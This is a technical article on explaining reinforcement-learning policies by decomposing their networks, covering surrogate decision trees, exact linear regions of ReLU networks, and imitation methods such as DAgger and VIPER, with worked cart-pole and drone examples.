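# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies by decomposing their neural networks, with uses in mission planning and agent modelling

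## What it means to decompose a policy network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score better. The rule it learns is usually stored in a neural network, a long series of calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why the agent acts as it does. People who have to rely on the agent, plan around it or learn from it need another way to explain its actions.

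One way to get such an account is to train a simpler model, such as a short series of yes-or-no tests, to copy the network's choices. Another is to take the network itself apart and find out what its pieces do. Both produce parts that a person can inspect, but the parts of a copy may not correspond to anything in the original network.

### Balancing a pole

Cart-pole is the standard first exercise in the field. A pole is hinged at its base to a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The usual software version is the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, one of a set of free test environments. The state (the description of the situation at one moment) is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle is changing. The agent has two actions, push left and push right, always with the same force. The reward is one point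 per time step. An episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version). The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, so here it is the number of steps the episode lasted.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" is a mediocre policy because it ignores how fast the pole is already swinging. A Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. If the pole leans right, a push to the right might have a Q-value of 180 and a push to the left a Q-value of 9. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the larger value.

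The agent has to learn those values from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update that a classic algorithm, Q-learning, makes after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received and s′ the next state; the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the current estimate for a push to the right is 50, the push earns one point, and the best estimate in the next state is 60. With γ at 0.99, the better-informed figure is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, and with α at 0.1, the estimate moves from 50 to 51.04. After many thousands of corrections, the estimates become good enough to act on.

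### Why the weights are not an explanation

The four numbers in cart-pole vary continuously, so no table could hold a value for every state. A neural network replaces the table. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the four numbers, adds a constant and passes on the result, commonly after replacing negative values with zero (a ReLU unit). Later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before. The last layer produces one number per action. In a deep Q-network, or DQN, these numbers are Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Other training methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. In either case the network implements a policy, so it is a policy network.

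Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN with 38,531 parameters on the 200-step version of cart-pole. It scored the maximum of 200 in all 100 test episodes. Anyone with the network's file can follow each multiplication from the state to the push. This gives a correct but nearly useless explanation, that the agent pushed right because one sum was larger than another.

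A single weight means little on its own, since its effect depends on the weights in later layers and on which units are at zero. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves the policy unchanged. Training favours long episodes, regardless of which arrangement of weights produces them, so it doesn't push the network towards parts that are easy to interpret. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) point out in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that even whole neurons are rarely meaningful in isolation. A large network also has too many neurons to examine one at a time.

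### From outside and from inside

To explain a network from outside, researchers run it, record the states it encounters and the actions it chooses, and train a simple model on those pairs. This training is called distillation, and the simple model is called a surrogate. (Engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast learned model of the environment, but such a simulator surrogate does not explain the policy.) For cart-pole, Dahlin and colleagues recorded 750 episodes, which gave about 148,000 state-action pairs after they balanced the two actions. The smallest decision tree that matched the network's perfect score had three tests, each defined by a choice of input and a threshold, for a total of six numbers.

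Reducing 38,531 numbers to six may not reveal what the original 38,531 were doing. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) accept that surrogates can reach reasonable performance and resemblance to the original policy, but note that the reader is still looking at an approximation.

One way to decompose a policy network is to explain the network itself through its parts. These might be regions of input where the whole network reduces to one linear formula, groups of neurons with a common function, or an internal plan. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "direct interpretability" for methods that work on a trained network without altering its design or extracting a second model, called a surrogate, from it. They argue that these methods will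 scale to large systems where surrogates struggle. Their paper is more a call to action than a test of that claim, and they concede that the field has no ground-truth explanations to check its results against.

Training a readable policy from the start also avoids the problem. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of decision tree both to imitate a network and to serve as a policy that reinforcement learning trains directly. A tree trained directly is itself the policy, so there is no original for it to misdescribe. But this doesn't help someone who already has a trained network and wants to understand it.

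The boundary is not completely sharp. Soligo and colleagues penalise long-distance connections during training, which encourages separate modules to form, and then search the trained network for those modules. Although they train the network to be easier to read, they still explain the network that acts, so their work belongs with the inside route.

Policy-network decomposition is part of explainable reinforcement learning, a field Saulières surveys using more than 250 papers selected up to 2024. Saulières sorts methods by what they explain: a whole policy, a particular sequence of behaviour, or a single action. Among methods for whole policies, he counts 34 works on surrogates, half of which use decision trees, and 54 on policies that are readable by construction. Readability was not a goal in at least a dozen of those 54, so the two groups are more evenly balanced than they appear. The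 survey has no separate policy-level category for decomposing a network from the inside. The closest is "visual analysis", which includes studies of the internal representations of DQNs.

### Following the steps and understanding the parts

"Readable" can mean at least two things, which Lipton (2016) distinguished in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Lipton wrote about supervised learning and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, but the distinction applies well to both.

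A model can be simulatable but barely decomposable. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distils an agent that plays the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree, whose inputs are 16 numbers that an image-processing network computes from the screen. In one case, the tree selects action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above its threshold of 0.81, feature 7 (0) is below 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08. A reader can follow these comparisons in a few seconds, but no one can say what feature 13 represents. *ReShap*'s trees for LunarLander, a game of landing a spacecraft, are much more decomposable because they test physical quantities such as vertical speed.

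The printed trees stop at three levels so that people can read them, but the reported scores come from the full, unpruned trees. Lipton had warned that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person may trace one decision easily but still not understand the policy as a whole.

Linear formulas need similar care. For one cart-pole agent, trained with PPO, Qian and colleagues obtained this surrogate, in which larger totals favour a push to the right:

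0.508 + 0.892 × position + 5.57 × velocity + 38.7 × angle + 5.94 × angular velocity

At their limits, the angle term contributes about 8.1 and the position term about 2.1, a ratio of roughly four to one. The angle's coefficient is more than forty times the position's, but the angle is in radians and cannot pass 0.21 before the episode ends, whereas the position can reach 2.4.

Both of Lipton's properties apply to the model that a person reads. Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants to work out which action their Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose. This is a fair test of the tree's simulatability, but a participant could answer every question correctly and still mispredict the network wherever it chooses a different action from the tree.

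### Three standards for an explanation

Whether an explanation is true to the network is a separate matter, and there are three standards for judging it.

Fidelity is the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. The distribution matters because a surrogate can agree with the original model across most of a region and still do badly right next to the case someone wants explained, as Burger (2026) found with classifiers in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*.

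The return gap is the difference in average return between the network and its surrogate when each controls the agent. It measures how well the surrogate would perform in place of the network.

An explanation is causally faithful if it identifies what produces the network's action, so that changing the identified part changes the action as predicted. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input, an internal activation or a weight. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains why weaker tests are not enough. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a network's internal activity. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

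In LunarLander, fidelity and return can diverge widely. Qian and colleagues distilled a rather weak DQN agent into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the likeliest. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. Agreement predicts return poorly because actions matter more in some states than in others, and one bad push can carry the lander into situations that the training data hardly covered. Qian and colleagues take return as their main measure, which is sensible for choosing a policy to replace the network but seems wrong for explaining it, since a model that earns twice the return is plainly behaving differently.

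In cart-pole, rules that earn good returns can give different explanations of the same agent. Qian and colleagues also fitted linear rules to their cart-pole agents with an older method, SILVER, and performance was comparable. For the PPO agent, the SILVER rule gives the pole's angle and angular velocity equal weight, while the ReShap rule above gives the angle about six and a half times as much weight as the angular velocity. When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is leaning 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the right but swinging back at 0.1 radians per second, the SILVER rule pushes the cart left and the ReShap rule pushes it right.

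At most one of them matches the network in that state, and running the network on that state would show which, if any. Even a match would not show that the network gives the angle the same weight as the rule does. Showing that would require varying only the angle, across many states, and checking that the push changes direction where the rule predicts.

This happens with decision trees as well as linear rules. Ding and colleagues report that trees trained to imitate a network can differ markedly from one run to the next, in structure and in which inputs appear important. They conclude that fidelity is not enough for a reliable interpretation.

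### What planners, instructors and safety engineers want

Mission planning means deciding which people, vehicles or units will do what, where and in what order, to reach an objective with limited time and resources and at tolerable risk. A planning staff normally draws up and compares several candidate plans, called courses of action. A reinforcement-learning agent can propose a course of action or play one out in simulation.

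Agent modelling means building a model that predicts what another agent, such as a teammate, opponent or trainee, will do. Working from outside the network is natural here, since few people have access to an opponent's network. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020), even heavily pruned trees predicted the actions of simulated agents on a track with average accuracy above 90%. Failures, which were measured separately, distinguished the two imitated policies more sharply than accuracy did.

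A planner mostly wants to know what a recommendation depends on, such as whether the plan would change if a bridge turned out to be closed. Lipton compares a bare prediction to an adviser who tells a student where to submit a paper but gives no reasons, so the student cannot combine the advice with what she already knows. A planner in that position needs an explanation that still holds when the facts change, so it must be causally faithful, at least near the current situation.

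An instructor wants a rule that trainees can remember and apply, so simulatability and a small return gap matter most. The rule need not match how the network chooses actions. It does need to match if the agent plays the opponent in an exercise and the instructor has to explain afterwards why it attacked when it did, because a plausible explanation that describes some other policy would teach trainees the wrong lesson.

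A safety engineer cannot rely on average agreement between a surrogate and the network, because the two may agree in 99% of states and differ in the 1% where something breaks. If the surrogate replaces the network, the engineer can check the surrogate without worrying about fidelity, but if the network stays in service, a guarantee about the surrogate does not automatically apply to the network. Soligo and colleagues list auditing and direct intervention among the uses of interpretability. An engineer who hopes to remove a dangerous behaviour by editing the network has to know which part of it produces that behaviour.

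## Splitting a network into exact linear pieces

Exact linear formulas can replace a surrogate for a large class of policy networks. If all the hidden units are ReLUs, the network is piecewise linear, and anyone who has the weights can work out the formula for each piece by matrix multiplication, without training data. The formulas are the same policy in a different notation, so they have 100% fidelity on any distribution of states and a return gap of zero, but the full description is long.

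### One formula for each pattern of switches

A ReLU unit is "on" when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is positive, and it then outputs that value. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. This switching is the unit's only nonlinearity. The activation pattern lists which hidden units are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, each network output is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. Mathematicians call such a function affine, though much of the literature on neural networks uses the term "linear".

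Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, write out the formula for any number of layers. With one hidden layer, and a constant k₂ added to the output, it is

output = W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁k₁ + k₂

Here x is the state, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the hidden and output layers, and k₁ holds the hidden units' constants. D₁ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, so multiplying by it sets the units that are off to zero. Each further hidden layer adds another W and D to the chain.

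The states that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. A unit in the first layer is on when its weighted sum is above zero, which puts the state on one side of a straight line (a plane or hyperplane if there are more than two inputs). Fixing which units are on therefore gives a set of linear inequalities, and the region contains the states that satisfy all of them. The same reasoning works for deeper layers, except that the border of a deeper unit bends wherever it crosses the border of an earlier one. The output never jumps between regions, because a ReLU unit's output reaches zero exactly where the unit switches off. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of a continuous piecewise-affine map, requiring neighbouring formulas to agree on their shared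 border.

### A drone with two hidden units

Suppose a drone has to keep deciding whether to continue its mission or return to base. Its policy network has two inputs, the battery level b and the distance to base d, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(b − d)

h2 = ReLU(d − 0.5)

z = 2h1 − 2h2 − 0.2

The drone continues if z is above zero and otherwise returns. Two switches allow four patterns, and in this network all four occur.

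| h1 | h2 | Region | z in that region | The drone continues if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | b ≤ d and d ≤ 0.5 | −0.2 | never |
| on | off | b > d and d ≤ 0.5 | 2(b − d) − 0.2 = 2b − 2d − 0.2 | b > d + 0.1 |
| off | on | b ≤ d and d > 0.5 | −2(d − 0.5) − 0.2 = 0.8 − 2d | never, as z is below −0.2 |
| on | on | b > d and d > 0.5 | 2(b − d) − 2(d − 0.5) − 0.2 = 2b − 4d + 0.8 | b > 2d − 0.4 |

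The matrix formula gives the same result. In the last row both units are on, so D₁ deletes nothing. The weights on b and d are 2 × (1, −1) − 2 × (0, 1) = (2, −4), and the constant is −2 × (−0.5) − 0.2 = 0.8.

Up to a distance of 0.5, the drone needs a battery level more than 0.1 above its distance. Beyond that, every extra 0.1 of distance raises the required battery level by 0.2. The two rules meet at d = 0.5, where both require a battery level above 0.6. At d = 0.7 the requirement reaches 1, and since the battery level cannot exceed 1, the drone always returns at that distance or farther.

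A planner can use these formulas directly to find exactly where the network's decision changes. At a distance of 0.6 with a battery of 0.75, the drone returns. It would have continued if the battery had been above 0.8 or the distance below 0.575, with the other value unchanged.

### The same network as a decision tree

An oblique decision tree can test a weighted sum of several inputs at each split, such as b − d ≤ 0, whereas an ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that oblique trees are equivalent to a class of networks built from ReLU units. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) then gave an algorithm that converts an ordinary ReLU policy network into an oblique tree, and proved that the two produce the same output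 for every input.

The algorithm takes the hidden units one by one, starting with the first layer, and makes each of them a test. On the "off" branch it replaces the unit by zero, and on the "on" branch by the unit's own formula. It then rewrites the next layer in terms of the original inputs. After the last hidden unit, each leaf holds one formula for the output. The drone's tree comes out as follows:

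- If b − d ≤ 0, test whether d ≤ 0.5. The leaves are z = −0.2 and z = 0.8 − 2d, and the drone returns in both.
- If b − d > 0 and d ≤ 0.5, continue if 2b − 2d − 0.2 > 0.
- If b − d > 0 and d > 0.5, continue if 2b − 4d + 0.8 > 0.

A shorter rule chooses the same action as the full tree in every state: continue if b is above both d + 0.1 and 2d − 0.4. But nothing in the shorter rule corresponds to h1, so it can't predict what would happen if an engineer forced h1 to zero. In that case, z could never rise above −0.2 and the drone would always return. The full tree predicts this because only the leaves on the "off" side of h1 remain.

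Branches of these trees can also be useful on their own. Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, treat each branch as a small policy. A network with two hidden units, like the drone's, contains nine of them if either unit may come first in the tree. They trained small networks on simple grid mazes and turned the branches into multi-step actions by repeating each for a set number of steps. They then selected the actions that would make earlier successful runs easiest to reproduce by choosing at random. In the hardest of three larger mazes, only the agent with these actions learned an optimal policy, out of all the agents compared. In one run there, it needed 10 decisions where single steps would have taken 39. A version that reused whole policies without splitting them did worse. Some branches therefore hold reusable behaviour, but a search picked them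 from a large pool, so this is weak evidence that a typical branch would make sense to a person.

### Answering "why" and "why not"

Explaining one decision doesn't require the whole tree. To explain why an action was chosen, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, list the inequalities that define the region containing the current state. They add the condition that the chosen action scores highest, then remove every inequality that the others already imply. For example, a drone at b = 0.9 and d = 0.6 continues, and the remaining conditions are d > 0.5 and b > 2d − 0.4. They remove b > d because it follows from those two.

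The method answers "why not the other action?" by first looking for that action elsewhere in the same region. If it never occurs there, the method flips one switch, then two, and so on, until it reaches a region where the action occurs. The explanation is the set of inequalities that separate the two regions. For example, a drone at b = 0.2 and d = 0.4 returns, and flipping h1 leads to a region where it could continue, so the answer to "why not continue?" is that b ≤ d. This answer is true but incomplete. With a battery of 0.45, the drone would be across that border but would still return, because it needs more than 0.5 to continue.

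Woods and colleagues have not yet tried these explanations on users, and they concede that the explanations are "arguably not very satisfying". Each hidden unit can add an inequality that involves every input. They suggest a shorter form that gives the range of each input within the region, but if the region has slanted boundaries, these ranges also include points outside it. For example, when both of the drone's hidden units are on, b and d each range from 0.5 to 1, but half of that square belongs to the region where h1 is off.

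### Regions in trained policies

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested whether training cuts the state space more finely where an agent goes most often, as one might expect, since this would let it control its movements more precisely there. They used four simulated bodies that learn to move (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer) and 18 network layouts with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers. They trained each layout five times with PPO for two million steps. They then joined each state to the next with a straight line and calculated exactly where the line crossed from one region into another. They defined density as the number of crossings divided by both the path length and the number of hidden units.

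Density rose by only about 50% during training along the paths of the finished policy. It fell along the paths that the agent was taking at each stage, because path length grew faster than the number of crossings. Paths made of random actions had about the same density as those of the finished policy. Cohan and colleagues conclude that learning mostly fine-tunes the function the network already computes and adds little complexity where the agent goes. A border between regions is therefore not in itself a sign of an important decision.

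Results were similar with another training algorithm, soft actor-critic, after the early phase of training. In LunarLander, density along the finished policy's paths also rose gradually, though density along the current paths didn't fall. Cohan and colleagues then trained new networks with the same layouts to copy the HalfCheetah policies until they earned similar returns, but the copies had much lower densities, with no general rise during training. The cause is unclear because the copies also started from a different kind of random weights. Still, networks that perform about equally well can evidently divide the state space quite differently, so a map of regions describes one particular network more than the skill it has learned.

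### The link to explicit model predictive control

Control engineers were using piecewise-affine policies long before this. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the system to compute, at every time step, the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon of future steps, within limits on the states and actions. It carries out the first action and then repeats the computation. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the best action is a piecewise-affine function of the current state. Explicit MPC computes all the pieces in advance, so the controller only has to find the piece that covers the current state and apply its formula.

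Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proved that ReLU networks of a known size can represent any such policy exactly. To save memory, they trained smaller networks to approximate it. For a pendulum on a cart with a horizon of ten steps, the exact policy has 1,638 regions and takes up 444.7 kB. A 4.77 kB network brought the system to rest only 3.8% more slowly. For two masses on springs with a horizon of seven steps, the exact policy has 2,317 regions. Both systems have just four state variables. Arranging the regions in a search tree was intractable for horizons of three steps or more.

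Each region of an explicit MPC policy corresponds to a set of limits that the best plan reaches, such as a motor at full force, and so has an engineering meaning, whereas a region of a trained network corresponds only to a set of units that are on. In principle, one could construct a similar optimisation problem from the network, since every continuous piecewise-affine function is a linear map of the solution to some problem of this type. But Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka describe the construction as very hard or even impossible to carry out as an algorithm, and the resulting problem need not resemble the reward that the agent was trained on.

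### Why an exact answer can be unreadable

With N hidden units there are at most 2^N patterns, but many of them contradict each other and never occur. For a single hidden layer with m units and n inputs (m at least n), the bounds that Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka collect give a maximum of

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. For the drone this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 32 units and the four inputs of cart-pole it is 41,449, and for 32 units and HalfCheetah's 17 inputs it is about 3 billion.

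Trained agents enter far fewer activation patterns than are possible. Orfanos and Lelis counted the patterns that policies with 32 hidden units entered during 100 episodes, and found roughly 190 in Swimmer, 2,000 in HalfCheetah and 5,000 in BipedalWalker. This is still too many to read. In HalfCheetah, the linear formula for each pattern has 18 numbers per joint, so 2,000 formulas have 36,000 numbers per joint, not counting those that define the regions' borders. A whole network with one layer of 32 units and a single output has only 609. Splitting the network makes the policy much longer because the same few units are reused in every region. Lee and Jaakkola point out that M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves.

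Removing the branches that an agent never visits shortens the tree, but the tree then no longer matches the network in unfamiliar states, which may be the ones a safety engineer worries about. Another option is to train a smaller network, since six hidden units give at most 64 patterns. In HalfCheetah, the policies of Orfanos and Lelis had an average return of 7,740 with six hidden units and 11,428 with 32, although in Swimmer the smaller networks did better. They assumed that such trees are readable and did not test this on people.

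The paper's most readable example is a network with a single hidden unit, which drives a car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. The paper summarises the policy as accelerating in whichever direction the car is already moving. Even with one unit, this summary is an approximation. It leaves out the terms that velocity outweighs, and dropping them reduced the average return from 92.8 to 92.2.

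Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that merely counting the regions is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer, so no efficient method works for all networks unless P = NP. They also found that published papers define a linear region in several non-equivalent ways, so counts from different papers may not be comparable.

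*REALM* (2026) merges the regions into a small number of "regimes", on each of which the network is approximately affine, and fits a simple model to each. The resulting description is shorter but no longer exact. Each model is a local surrogate, so its fidelity has to be measured like that of any other surrogate.

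## Extracting decision trees by imitation

A tree derived exactly from a network's weights can have thousands of branches. To get one small enough to read, researchers usually fit an ordinary decision tree to the network's behaviour. The network is called the teacher and the tree the student. Methods differ in which states they collect to train the student and in how heavily they penalise each mistake.

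### Behaviour cloning and its weakness

Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, fits the student to states and actions recorded while the teacher controls the agent. Dahlin and colleagues produced their three-test cart-pole tree in much the same way.

The student can start making mistakes when it takes control, because its own actions then determine which states come next. A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recordings contain few steep angles. One or two wrong pushes by the student can tilt the pole further than the teacher ever let it go. The student has no examples of angles that steep, so it is more likely to push the wrong way again.

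Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the episode's length. Let J be the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the student's error rate on the states that the teacher visits. Then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

Roughly, the student has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps. In an episode of 200 steps, an error rate of 0.1% means one wrong action every five episodes, as long as the student stays in states the teacher visits. If mistakes had no after-effects, the extra cost would be at most 0.2 per episode, but the bound is 40. The bound can't be tightened in general, because in some tasks the extra cost does grow this way.

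*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to a student's inability to get back on track after a mistake, so this growth matters less in the many tasks where recovery is easy. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound at most quadratically when the agent picks from a list of actions, as in cart-pole, but can compound exponentially in continuous control, where the agent sets quantities such as the force on a joint.

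### DAgger: the student acts and the teacher labels

An obvious remedy is to collect examples where the student actually goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The teacher plays some episodes, and the algorithm fits a first student to them.
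2. That student plays the next episodes. For each state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have chosen there.
3. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new student to the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, it keeps the student that did best in validation.

The training data thus includes the student's mistakes and the right way to respond to them. Labelling so many states would be slow for a human teacher, but a policy network can label as many as needed. DAgger is still widely used, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

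The guarantee for DAgger, after enough rounds, is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + O(1)

Here ε is the lowest error rate that a student of the chosen type can achieve on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow in proportion to T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, querying the teacher gives no advantage over behaviour cloning.

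### VIPER: some mistakes cost more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher as one mistake, whether it costs a fraction of a point or the whole episode. A teacher with a Q-function can supply better information, since its Q-values estimate what each wrong action would cost. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used them in VIPER, the algorithm on which most later tree extraction builds. Each round has four steps, followed by a final choice:

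1. Sample trajectories. The latest student plays several episodes (in the first round the teacher does), and the teacher labels every state.
2. Aggregate. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds.
3. Resample. VIPER draws a new training set from the collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight, V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).
4. Fit a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that builds the tree from the top down. At each node it picks the input and threshold that best separate the actions in the data, without looking ahead to later tests.
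5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

V(s) is the return to expect if the teacher continues from state s, so the weight is the return that the worst possible action would throw away. Suppose the cart-pole collection contains three states equally often, with these Q-values:

| State | Q, push right | Q, push left | Weight | Share of the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
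| Pole upright, cart centred | 190 | 189 | 190 − 189 = 1 | 0.5% |
| Pole leaning slightly right | 185 | 157 | 185 − 157 = 28 | 14% |
| Pole leaning far right | 180 | 9 | 180 − 9 = 171 | 85.5% |

Before resampling, a tree that pushes the wrong way in any one of these states has an error rate of one third. After resampling, the error rate is 0.5% if the mistake is in the upright state and 85.5% if it is in the state where the pole leans far right. A tree with too few branches to get every state right will therefore err first in the upright state, where a mistake is harmless.

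Teachers trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO have no Q-function. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the margin between the teacher's two highest action scores. Both are proxies that may mislead when a network strongly favours one action but the choice hardly affects the return.

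### What the theory promises

Bastani and colleagues prove their guarantee for a more general algorithm, Q-DAgger, which is DAgger with mistakes weighted in this way. They define J as minus the return, so J(student) − J(teacher) is the return gap. The proof starts from the fact that this gap exactly equals T times the average of V(s) − Q(s, student's action) over the states the student visits. This difference is the return lost if the student chooses only the action in s and the teacher finishes the episode.

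The weight V(s) − min Q(s, a) is an upper limit on each loss. With ε now standing for the lowest *weighted* error that a student of the chosen type can achieve on the collected states, the bound is

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + Õ(1)

The last term does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound holds with high probability for at least one of the students produced if the number of rounds, which has to grow roughly with T², is large enough.

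In Q-DAgger's bound, ε takes over the role of DAgger's factor u, but counts the loss from a mistake only in states where the student errs. Suppose the best available cart-pole student errs in 1% of states over 200 steps, and only in states like the upright one, where a mistake loses one point. Q-DAgger's main term is then 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2 points. DAgger's u has to cover the worst possible mistake in any state, which loses 171 points in the table, so DAgger's main term is 171 × 200 × 0.01 = 342 points, more than the maximum reward for an episode.

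Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which the student that agrees with the teacher more often earns a lower return. In one version, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 19 squares and has 30 steps. A prize of 30 lies one step below the second square from the left end. A prize of 29.5 lies at the right end, and the left end is empty. The teacher walks left for eight squares, steps down and collects 30. Suppose only two students are possible, "always go left" and "always go right".

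The left-going student makes the teacher's choice in nine of the ten squares it visits, but it earns nothing because its one mistake is to walk past the prize. The right-going student earns 29.5, although it makes the teacher's choice only in the last of its ten squares. In the other nine, the teacher would turn round and head for the larger prize. Minimising Q-DAgger's loss would select the right-going student, whereas minimising the number of disagreements would select the left-going one.

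The right-going student is clearly the better replacement for the teacher, but it is a very poor explanation because it misreports nearly every choice the teacher makes. VIPER's weighting involves a milder form of the same tradeoff. When a tree is too small to copy the whole policy, the weighting concentrates its branches on states where the choice of action most affects return, and fidelity drops elsewhere. An unweighted tree may therefore be better for a planner who wants to know what the network would do in an ordinary, low-stakes state.

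The guarantee does not cover VIPER's trees. Its proof assumes a convex loss, meaning that the loss at an average of two parameter settings is never higher than the average of their losses. A tree's loss isn't convex, because moving a threshold slightly can change the action for a whole group of states at once, and a test on the pole's angle can't be averaged with a test on the cart's speed. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic. The theory therefore supports only the choice of weights, and the evidence for VIPER itself has to come from experiments.

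### How large the trees were

One of the original VIPER experiments, from 2018, used the Atari game Pong. The teacher was a DQN that played from screen images and won every game 21–0, while VIPER used a short list of quantities, such as the position and velocity of the ball. After 80 rounds of ten episodes each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also won 21–0. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. For an average score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459.

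A tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum return of 200 on a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move right. On HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a return of 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees whose safety properties they could prove, and these were small enough for a computer to check. Only the cart-pole tree is easy for a person to read. The Pong tree has 769 nodes, 384 of which are tests. It also can't directly mirror the teacher's internal steps, because the teacher computes from pixels and the tree from positions and speeds.

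More recent results for VIPER are weaker. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a competing method, ran VIPER with PPO teachers. VIPER matched its teacher in cart-pole but scored 164 in LunarLander against the teacher's 283. In DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, it scored 0.55 against 0.97. Using log-probabilities or similar substitutes for Q-values may partly explain the shortfall, though *DiPRL* attributes it to distillation in general.

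### Changing the tree, the teacher or the goal

One response is to train a student more expressive than a single tree. MoËT, a 2019 extension of VIPER, trains several trees on different regions of the state space and combines their outputs. The borders between regions can be slanted, whereas an ordinary tree can only approximate a slanted border with many small steps. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, judged the improvement over VIPER too small to justify a policy that is harder to read.

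Another approach is to train the teacher so that a tree can represent it exactly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) does this by changing the task. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task in terms of its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) In the modified task, the policy network receives only a lower and an upper bound for each input instead of the state itself. The bounds start as wide as possible. At each step, the network can either test an input against a threshold, which narrows the bounds and incurs a small penalty, or take a real action, after which the bounds reset.

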